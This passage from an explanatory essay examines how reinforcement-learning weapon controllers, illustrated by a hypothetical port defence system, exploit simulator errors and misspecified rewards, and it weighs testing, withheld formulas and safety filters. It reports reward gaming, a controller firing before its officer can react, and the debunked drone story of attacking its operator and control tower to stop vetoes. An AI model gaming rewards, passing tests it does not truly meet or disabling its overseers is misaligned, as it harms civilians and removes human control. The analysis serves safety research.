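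More accurate simulators didn't reliably produce better policies. Singh trained several simulators on 6 million steps from the physics model, and one of these predicted the robot's motion better than the released simulator at 1, 8 and 100 steps ahead. Policies trained in these simulators still didn't walk, although Singh traced part of the failure to mistakes in how the simulators were built. Singh also made 18 slightly retrained copies of the released simulator. All 18 were more accurate than the original at 1 and 8 steps ahead, but 13 produced failing policies.

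Singh also took the policy that was known to walk, ran it in each simulator, and measured how well it still walked. This simpler check ranked the simulators by the quality of the policies trained in them much better than their error eight steps ahead did, though it wasn't the audit's main test. The port's developers could run a similar check with a hand-written weapon whose mistakes they already know. If the weapon doesn't make those mistakes in the simulated harbour, they have little reason to trust a controller trained there.

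### Keeping a controller where the simulator is right

Another remedy is to stop the controller from leaving the conditions in which the simulator is accurate. Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, did this with a robotic fish that swims by beating a soft tail. Their simulator calculates thrust from the speed of the tail alone. If *A* is the size of the stroke and *f* the number of strokes per second, then

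speed = *A* × 2π*f*, and thrust is proportional to speed²

In the simulator, a stroke of 20 degrees once per second gives the same thrust as a stroke of 2 degrees ten times per second. In real water the thrust differs, because a real fish gets much of its thrust from swirls that its large strokes leave behind. The simulator cannot represent these swirls.

A policy that controlled the motor directly learned the small, fast flutter. Maloney and colleagues had checked their model of the water only for slower strokes, mostly below 4 per second. Only 44 per cent of the policy's tail motion, measured by the power in its velocity, was in that range. Limiting the motor's speed didn't help, because the policy then made even smaller, faster strokes.

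They then made the policy choose the size, timing and direction of a regular stroke and capped the stroke's frequency, which raised the share to 97 per cent. In an outdoor pool, the real fish came within 5 cm of the target in 11 of 22 undisturbed attempts and within 20 cm in 13. When people pushed it, stirred the water or released it awkwardly, it came within 20 cm in 7 of 8 attempts.

Maloney and colleagues never ran the fluttering policy on the real fish, so nobody knows whether it would have failed. They also trained the policies with different versions of the water and motor models, so the comparison is loose. The study shows that training moved into a region where nobody had checked the simulator, and that a simple limit prevented this.

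At the port, engineers could forbid shots beyond the range at which they have tested real shells. That would stop the controller from exploiting the simulator's lack of wind, but it wouldn't protect the fishing boats, which are well within range. Restricting the controller to conditions where the simulator is accurate helps only with the simulator's errors.

### Why a good average isn't enough

A simple example illustrates the pattern in these results. Suppose a simulator is right in 99 of 100 kinds of situation, but in the other it gives a reward of 10 points per step where the real world would give none. If a policy spends 1 per cent of its time in that situation, its score is overstated by 0.1 points per step, which hardly matters. If training leads the policy to exploit the error and spend 80 per cent of its time there, the overstatement rises to 8 points per step. The simulator is as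 accurate as before, but the policy has changed how often the error comes up, much as the enemy at the port changes the traffic.

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, treat the problem as a game between two players. One player chooses a policy π that makes the simulator as misleading as possible. The other chooses a simulator that limits the damage. If V(π, real) is what the policy earns in the real world and V(π, sim) is what it earns in the simulator, the goal is

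minimise over simulators [ the largest value of |V(π, real) − V(π, sim)| over all policies ]

This way of training a simulator minimises the worst error that any policy could reach, whereas the usual way minimises the average error on recorded data.

Dann and colleagues proved that finding the worst policy is equivalent to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the reward is the simulator's own error at each step. An agent with that reward goes where the simulator is most wrong, and the developers then collect real data there. The method resembles adaptive stress testing but looks for failures in the simulator instead of the weapon. In experiments on control tasks, it reduced errors in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

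The method needs real-world data from exactly the situations that a misleading policy steers into. A robotics laboratory can collect such data, but a navy can't easily arrange real attacks through a fishing fleet.

It also depends on the reward, which the main analysis assumes is known and correct. In that analysis, a simulator counts as perfect if every policy earns the same reward in it as in reality. Dann and colleagues give the example of a television showing static in the background, which a simulator can omit because it doesn't affect the reward. A fishing boat beside the aim point doesn't affect the port's original reward either, so a simulator without the boat would also count as perfect. A method designed to prevent simulator exploitation could therefore remove the boat, even though a better reward would need to account for it.

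### The drone that attacked its operator

A famous story about a weapon gaming its reward describes events that never happened. On June 1, 2023, the Guardian reported that an AI drone had "killed" its operator in an American Air Force simulation. The source was Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. In the story, as Wood (2023) recounts in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, the drone earned points for destroying air defences, but its operator sometimes forbade an attack, so it killed the operator. When told not to do that, it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it.

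The Air Force said it had conducted no such simulation. Hamilton then said the story was a thought experiment and that "we've never run that experiment", but maintained that the outcome was plausible. The story is therefore evidence only of what one officer worried about.

The story of the drone that attacks its operator is still useful as a thought experiment because it shows which assumptions such a failure requires. The simulator must contain the operator and the tower as objects that the drone can hit. Destroying them must stop the vetoes and leave the drone able to collect points. During training, the drone must also happen to attack its own side often enough to learn that doing so earns more points. If the programmer represents the operator's veto as a simple yes or no, there is no operator or tower for the drone to attack. The port controller that fires before its officer can react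 is a less dramatic version of the story and needs much weaker assumptions.

Wood argues that a drone that fired on its operator during testing would never pass the Pentagon's review, and that testing exists to find such behaviour. This is convincing for a drone that attacks its own control tower, which nobody could overlook, but a slightly faster shot at a silent boat is much easier to miss.

### What flies today

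How much of this applies to real weapons depends on how many use controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and keeps those that score well. A weapon described as "AI" may not have such a controller. Engineers can train a network to recognise ships in labelled photographs, or to copy recordings of human pilots, without reinforcement learning. They can also write the rules by hand and buy only the image recognition.

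The other methods can still go wrong. A recogniser will learn to classify boats without a transponder signal as hostile if the people who label its training pictures use that signal to decide. A network that copies pilots will copy their bad habits. But if a policy learns only by imitation, its training doesn't reward it for finding a loophole that none of its teachers used.

The clearest cases of learned control are experimental fighters. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) described the X-62A, a modified F-16, as the only high-performance aircraft that had demonstrated autonomous air combat in live flight. Search, an Air Force test pilot, credited reinforcement learning with reliable results in that programme. However, the X-62A's agent received its opponent's data directly instead of working it out from sensors. The flights used a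 real aircraft but kept the perfect information that had made the AlphaDogfight result hard to interpret.

There has been a lot of activity since then.

- In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced flights in which an AI agent controlled a modified standard F-16. A pilot on board could take over with a switch. DARPA describes the aircraft as a testbed, and its announcement doesn't name the training method.
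- The Swedish company Saab flew its own AI agents on a Gripen E fighter in trials of combat beyond visual range. According to Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials*, the agents use "various AI techniques" and learn over millions of simulated flight hours, as the developers evaluate their actions against defined objectives. That sounds a lot like reinforcement learning, at least for some of them. Saab had earlier flown an agent from the German company Helsing, as Sällström (2026) notes in *Saab har låtit egna AI-agenter flyga Gripen*.
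- On October 26, 2026, two of Anduril's FQ-44A Fury drones flew coordinated combat manoeuvres in Nevada, according to Καραϊωσηφίδης (2026), in *FQ-44A Fury*. They used Hivemind, AI software from the company Shield AI. The tactics were for combat beyond visual range, as Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*.

Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that AI systems regularly fly mock dogfights within visual range, and that combat at longer range is the next step. At that range, the agent has to decide what a distant radar contact is, a task closer to the port's problem.

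The Fury's flights show why the label should be used carefully. *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests* (Losey, 2025) reported that Anduril emphasised the aircraft's semi-autonomous piloting when it first flew in October 2025. But an aircraft can follow a flight plan, hold formation and return to base with ordinary control software. Even if the policy for flying is learned, the rules for firing may be written by hand, and the fishermen's safety would then depend mostly on those rules.

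There is less evidence about cheap armed drones. What is known about the Russian V2U and Geran drones is consistent with their using learned image recognition and hand-written rules for everything else. The evidence doesn't justify assuming either that thousands of reward-trained weapons are already being used in war or that none are.

Engineers may also have good reasons to avoid reinforcement learning. Search tried several methods on a simple task, flying a simulated F-16 through a tunnel about 1.5 nautical miles long. A short hand-written controller did it reliably, and a network trained to copy an autopilot also succeeded. Reinforcement learning succeeded only some of the time when given a few sensor readings and failed when given many. Search recommends the simplest reliable method. The study was small and done by one person, and AI has advanced quickly since. But a navy that follows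 this advice will often end up with a fixed-logic weapon.

### When the concern carries over

The trouble known from misspecified rewards carries over to a weapon if its development meets three conditions.

**Some process searches many policies and keeps the ones that score well.** Reinforcement learning always does this, and so does a coding agent that rewrites hand-written rules thousands of times. The condition therefore depends on how the developers arrived at the weapon's behaviour, not on whether the weapon contains a neural network.

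**The reward omits part of the intent, and the omission can reverse a choice.** The reward must be hackable, as Skalse and colleagues define the term, over the policies that the search considers. The port's original reward is hackable because it ranks firing immediately higher than looking first.

**Training can exploit the omission.** The relevant situation has to occur in training, the controller has to be able to act on it, and training has to find the behaviour that earns more reward. Suppose an agent picks among 10 actions at random, and a loophole requires a particular sequence of *k* actions. The chance of finding it in one attempt is 10⁻ᵏ. In a million attempts, the agent finds a one-step loophole about 100,000 times, but an eight-step loophole only 0.01 times on average. Osei's cleaning robot learned to hide dirt under the rug because doing so took one action. Firing at a silent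 boat is about as easy to find.

That arithmetic gives a lower limit on what a search can reach. Rewards for intermediate steps, such as those of Pope and colleagues, are meant to guide an agent through long sequences that it would never find by chance, and they can also guide it to a loophole that takes many steps to reach. A larger training budget also lets the search reach further, so a reward that was harmless in one training run may cause harm in a larger one.

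| Case | Many policies searched | Reward omits part of the intent | Omission within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written port weapon, no choice by score | No | No reward, though the formula has the gap | No |
| Trained port controller, fishing boats in the simulator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trained port controller, no fishing boats in the simulator | Yes | Yes | No |
| Head-on attacks in the AlphaDogfight Trials | Yes | Only if survival after the kill matters | Probably not, without simulated debris |
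| Drone that attacks its operator | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |

A "no" in the last column doesn't make a weapon safe. The controller trained without fishing boats may still shoot at them, because the only silent boats in its training were attackers. Policies can also exploit a simulator even if the reward omits nothing, as Singh's did when they fell over despite being rewarded for walking.

For the port, then, the maker has to change both the simulator and the reward. A penalty for hitting fishing boats has no effect on training unless the simulator includes them. If the maker adds the boats without the penalty, only the half point deducted for each shot discourages the controller from firing at them.

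## When the reward and the test use the same formula

The maker of a trained port controller needs a reward, and the navy already has a formula that defines failure. Using that formula for both training and testing saves work and seems fair, because the maker then trains for exactly what the navy will check. Engineers can turn the formula's robustness score into a reward, or search for encounters in which the controller fails and train it on those.

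### The robustness score as a reward

The port formula's robustness score is the smallest margin over all shots, so there is only one number for the whole run. An agent learns more easily from feedback at every step.

Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026), in *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, recalculate the score as the run goes on and reward each change. Without their scaling factors, the main part of the reward is

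reward at step *t* = score of the run up to *t* − score of the run up to *t* − 1

The table applies this to the run in which the port weapon fires three times. The score starts at 0.

| Distance to the nearest broadcasting vessel | Score so far | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 km | 1.1 | +1.1 |
| 2.4 km | 0.4 | −0.7 |
| 5.0 km | 0.4 | 0 |

The rewards add up to 0.4, the final score of the run. A controller that maximises its total reward therefore also maximises the score that the navy's testers will read.

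Like the formula, the reward doesn't account for unmarked fishing boats, and it may even favour firing at them. A silent boat fishing alone, 9 km from the nearest broadcasting ship, has a margin of 7 km, while an attack boat near the ferry route may have a margin of 0.1 km. Designers could cap the margin, but only if they noticed the problem.

The method also needs fixes for cases the formula does cover. If the weapon fires 1.5 km from a ferry, the score drops to −0.5. Because the score depends only on the smallest margin, another shot at 1.8 km doesn't lower it further. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner therefore add a separate penalty for every moment of violation.

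They also point out that a high average score doesn't guarantee a high chance of passing. Suppose one controller passes nine runs in ten by 3 km and fails the tenth by 0.1 km, for an average of 2.69. Another passes every run by 1 km, so it earns a lower average reward even though it never fails.

Krsmanović and Finkbeiner tested the approach on six tasks in two small simulated worlds. Their agents practised the parts of a specification before the whole. One task was to reach a target on a grid of 100 cells without hitting any of 14 obstacles. These agents succeeded in 85 per cent of test episodes, compared with 74 per cent for agents that had a robustness reward but no staged practice, and 38 per cent for agents rewarded only for finishing the task. In a continuous version, they succeeded in 64 per cent of episodes, while one of the five other methods succeeded in 14 per cent and the other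 four never did. On the simpler tasks, a robustness reward worked about as well without the staged practice.

An episode counted as a success if its score on the same specification was positive. That is reasonable on a grid, where the whole task is to reach the target and avoid the obstacles. At the port, the same measure would show how well the training had worked, but nothing about fishing boats.

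### Training on the failures that a search finds

In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated vessel to obey the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea. They used temporal logic to write three of the rules, which cover crossing, meeting head-on and overtaking. Each round of training had four steps.

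1. The program draws 16 starting situations with two vessels.
2. For each one, a search tries up to 320 times to find movements of the other vessel that make the learning vessel break a rule. The other vessel has to obey the rules itself.
3. The resulting encounters go into a pool of 1,024 and replace the oldest ones.
4. The learning vessel trains on random encounters from the pool. Its reward includes a penalty for breaking the formal rules.

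The next round searches for failures of the improved vessel. Müller and colleagues tried three search methods and compared the results with those of ordinary training on random encounters.

| Share of test runs | Ordinary training | Training on found failures |
|---|---|---|
| *Random encounters* | | |
| Reached the goal | 75.1% | 44.3–46.7% |
| A rule applied | 21.0% | 33.1–37.6% |
| Obeyed the rule when one applied | 78.3% | 89.2–90.0% |
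| Obeyed, including runs where no rule applied | 95.7% | 96.3–96.6% |
| *Encounters that the searches produced* | | |
| Obeyed the rule when one applied | 35.9% | 71.7–73.3% |

The improvement on random encounters is good evidence, because the retrained vessels hadn't trained on them. The larger improvement in the last row is weaker evidence, since those encounters came from the retrained vessels' own pools.

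The overall compliance rate hides most of the difference because a vessel that never gets into a situation covered by the rules passes, much like a weapon that never fires. The retrained vessels obeyed more often when a rule applied, but a rule also applied more often, so violations fell only from 4.3 per 100 runs to between 3.4 and 3.7. The retrained vessels also reached their goal much less often, which Müller and colleagues describe as a trade-off between compliance and progress.

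At the port, this kind of search would soon find the case where the ferry is 1.9 km from an attack boat, and training would teach the controller to hold fire. But the pool would contain few unmarked boats, so the controller would have little chance to learn from a penalty for killing fishermen, even if the reward included one. Once the formula covers those boats, the same loop helps protect the fishermen, because every shot near one of them becomes a training case.

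### What a pass is worth after training

In both experiments, training stopped before the failures disappeared. The grid agent still failed 15 per cent of the time, and the retrained vessels broke about a tenth of the rules that applied to them. A test that uses the same formula as the reward is useful at that stage, because it shows that training is unfinished.

Suppose the port's maker keeps training until the formula records no failures. The resulting controller might be careful, with an *r* of 0.05, or reckless, with an *r* of 0.9. Either would pass the navy's test, so if the navy thought the two equally likely before the test, it should still think so afterwards.

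Human reviewers can do better. In ordinary traffic, the reckless controller makes an unrecorded wrong engagement in *s* × *r* = 0.009 of encounters. The chance that a reviewer who watches *n* random encounters sees at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.009)ⁿ

For 50 encounters, this is about 36 per cent. If someone instead picks 50 encounters with boats that have no transponders, the chance is 1 − 0.1⁵⁰, or almost 100 per cent. Even two such encounters are more informative than 50 random ones, as the table shows. The last column again assumes that the navy started at 50 per cent.

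| Result | Chance if careful | Chance if reckless | Chance afterwards that the controller is reckless |
|---|---|---|---|
| It passes the shared formula | about 100% | about 100% | 50% |
| No wrong engagement in 50 random encounters | 98% | 64% | 39% |
| No wrong engagement in 2 encounters with unmarked boats | 90% | 1% | 1% |

This assumes that reviewers recognise every wrong engagement they watch. If they recognise only half, the 36 per cent falls to 20, but discovery is still nearly certain with 50 chosen encounters.

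To choose encounters well, somebody has to think of unmarked boats. A reviewer who hasn't thought of them can still improve the odds of seeing a wrong shot by watching random shots instead of random encounters. Suppose the weapon fires 200 justified shots and 9 wrong ones per 1,000 encounters. A random sample of 50 shots then has an 89 per cent chance of including a wrong one. Watching them takes no more work than watching 50 encounters, most of which would end without a shot.

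The chosen encounters give a fair estimate of *r*, to within about 8 percentage points for 50 encounters. They don't show how often the weapon will go wrong in use, because the reviewers picked them for being unusual. But the navy can multiply the estimate of *r* by a value of *s* from a survey of the harbour.

### Withheld formulas, other simulators and live trials

The navy could ask another team to write a test formula and hide it from the maker. This is realistic because the Department of Defense wrote its guidebook mainly for independent government test teams. But if both teams start from a requirements document that mentions only "vessels broadcasting an identity signal", they will probably leave out the same boats. The second team should start from the navy's intent and talk to people who know the harbour.

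A withheld formula also becomes less useful each time the maker learns a test result. Suppose a reckless controller has a 10 per cent chance of passing the test. If the maker can submit ten retrained versions, each with the same independent chance, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. The navy would have to limit the number of attempts or write new tests.

Running the controller in a different simulator is a good way to check whether it exploits flaws in the first one, as Singh's audit of walking robots showed. But this doesn't correct the formula, so a shot beside an unmarked fishing boat could pass in any simulator.

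Live trials add real sensors, real weather and boats that nobody programmed. The guidebook recommends combining them with simulation, which it calls live, virtual and constructive testing. Live trials are expensive, and the navy cannot fire at real fishermen, so it would have to use empty boats or disarm the weapon and record where it would have fired. A trial with 20 ordinary encounters has only a 17 per cent chance of including one of the reckless controller's unrecorded wrong engagements. The main advantage of a live trial may be that people are present, because a fisherman who learns that the weapon has aimed at the boat will complain regardless of what the formula records.

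### A filter that overrides the controller

These checks all happen before the weapon enters service. Run-time assurance, often called a safety filter, is a separate mechanism that works during service, overriding a controller that is about to break a safety limit. Müller and colleagues suggest adding a safety filter to their vessel because training alone doesn't guarantee that the vessel will obey the rules.

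Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a filter on the X-62A, the modified F-16 that has also flown AI agents. The filter predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre now, in this case a level turn of 180 degrees. It then calculates *h*, which is at bottom the smallest margin to any limit along that path, and mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

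command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−β*h*)

At the edge of the safe region, *h* is 0 and λ is 1, so the filter has full control. With β = 1, λ falls to 0.37 when *h* is 1 and to 0.05 when *h* is 3, so a pilot far from any limit barely notices the filter.

The tests took place on five flights between September 9 and 20, 2024. A human pilot flew the aircraft and tried to break the limits, which included a floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet and a boundary on the map. The filter completed all 14 test points. It was sometimes more cautious than necessary, and the aircraft bobbed when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit.

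A pilot who tries to exceed the limits tests the filter harder than one who cooperates. But if the 14 test points were a random sample of hard situations, 14 successes would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 19 per cent. A learned controller might also find commands that no pilot would try. The filter's guarantee depends on a simplified model that treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind.

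The aircraft's physical limits also matter. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) simulated a related filter that also keeps aircraft apart. They note that simply capping the filter's commands at what an aircraft can do would lose the formal guarantee. Singletary and colleagues chose their method partly because it allows for such caps.

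None of these tests involved choosing a target. If the port's filter enforces the 2 km rule and the nearest broadcasting ship is 6 km from the aim point, the margin is 4 km and the filter allows the shot, even with a silent fishing boat 0.3 km away. A more useful filter would block any shot at a silent contact until a camera had been on it for 10 seconds. This would stop the controller from saving time by skipping the camera check, though it wouldn't determine who is a civilian.

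### Whether agents come to depend on the filter

A filter that blocks every unsafe action during training may also prevent the controller from learning to avoid such actions itself.

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, then tested them with the filter on and off. They found that agents sometimes become dependent on the filter. The table gives docking success rates for one training algorithm and one type of filter.

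| Docking task | Penalty when the filter stepped in | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Penalising agents each time the filter intervened made them less likely to rely on it but didn't prevent reliance. Agents with identical settings also turned out differently depending on their random starting points. Across the experiments, the agents that did best without a filter were usually those that had trained without one and lost points for breaking the limits.

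More recent work accepts a policy's dependence on its safety filter, provided the filter stays on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) cites earlier findings that a policy unaware of its filter may keep attempting unsafe actions. It proves that a policy trained through a filter can eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the safety limits. *FAITH* (2026) leaves safety out of the task reward and lets the policy adapt to the filter's interventions.

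In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the same filter during and after training for four-legged robots that play a touchdown game. In simulation, their robots won more often than those from eight other methods. A filter may also have effects that a reward can't easily reproduce. *Learning When to Act* (2026) removed both its filter and the associated penalty, and one measure of how far a simulated quadrotor strayed rose from 2.33 to 6.99.

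The right view for a weapon depends on how the filter can fail. The port's filter uses the transponder receiver to locate ferries. If an enemy jams the receiver, the filter detects no ships to protect, and a controller that relied on it may fire right beside a ship. The navy should test the controller with the filter off as well as on. It should also record every intervention, because a controller that the filter stops 50 times a night is unsafe even if its formal record is perfect.

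### Limits that a formula can state completely

An engineer could object that sharing a formula is often right. If an aircraft must stay above 18,700 feet, the reward, the filter and the test should all use 18,700 feet. A second team that wrote a different altitude rule would only cause confusion. The same goes for a boundary on a map. Molnar and colleagues express such limits as signed distances, positive on the safe side and negative on the other.

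The objection is correct for these limits. Once the altitude is known, no other fact about the flight can change whether the aircraft went below the floor. But learning that a fishing boat was beside the aim point can reverse a fair verdict on a shot that satisfied the 2 km rule. We can tell the two kinds of formula apart by checking whether any fact the formula ignores would change the verdict.

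| Rule | Ignored fact that could change the verdict |
|---|---|
| Stay above 18,700 feet | None |
| Stay inside the boundary | None |
| Turn by more than 20 degrees when giving way | A third vessel in the way |
| Never fire within 2 km of a broadcasting vessel | An unmarked boat at the aim point, or a ferry about to be rammed |

The turning rule is an intermediate case. The rules at sea require a vessel that gives way to make a detectable change of course, which Müller and colleagues set at 20 degrees. That works for two vessels in open water, but they warn that obeying every rule at once may be impossible with more vessels.

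The navy can check a formula by showing officers varied test runs and asking whether they would overturn any of the formula's verdicts. If they accept 60 out of 60, the share of bad verdicts among such runs is probably below 5 per cent. The runs must differ in things the formula leaves out, such as unmarked boats, or the officers will have nothing to object to.

A complete formula can still contain the wrong number. A floor of 18,700 feet is too low over a 19,000-foot mountain. Somebody has to judge whether the limit suits the place and the mission, but they can do that once, before training, instead of reviewing every run.

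Even when the reward and the test should share a formula, the test should use its own measurements. On the X-62A, the filter capped the acceleration it commanded at 4 g, but the acceleration measured on board briefly exceeded that limit by a fraction of a g. A test that checked only the commands would have missed this. At the port, the maker and the navy can safely share the line on the chart beyond which the weapon must not fire. But the navy should use its own radar to measure where the shells land, because an error in the weapon's navigation would affect the controller, the filter and any test that relied on the same position data.
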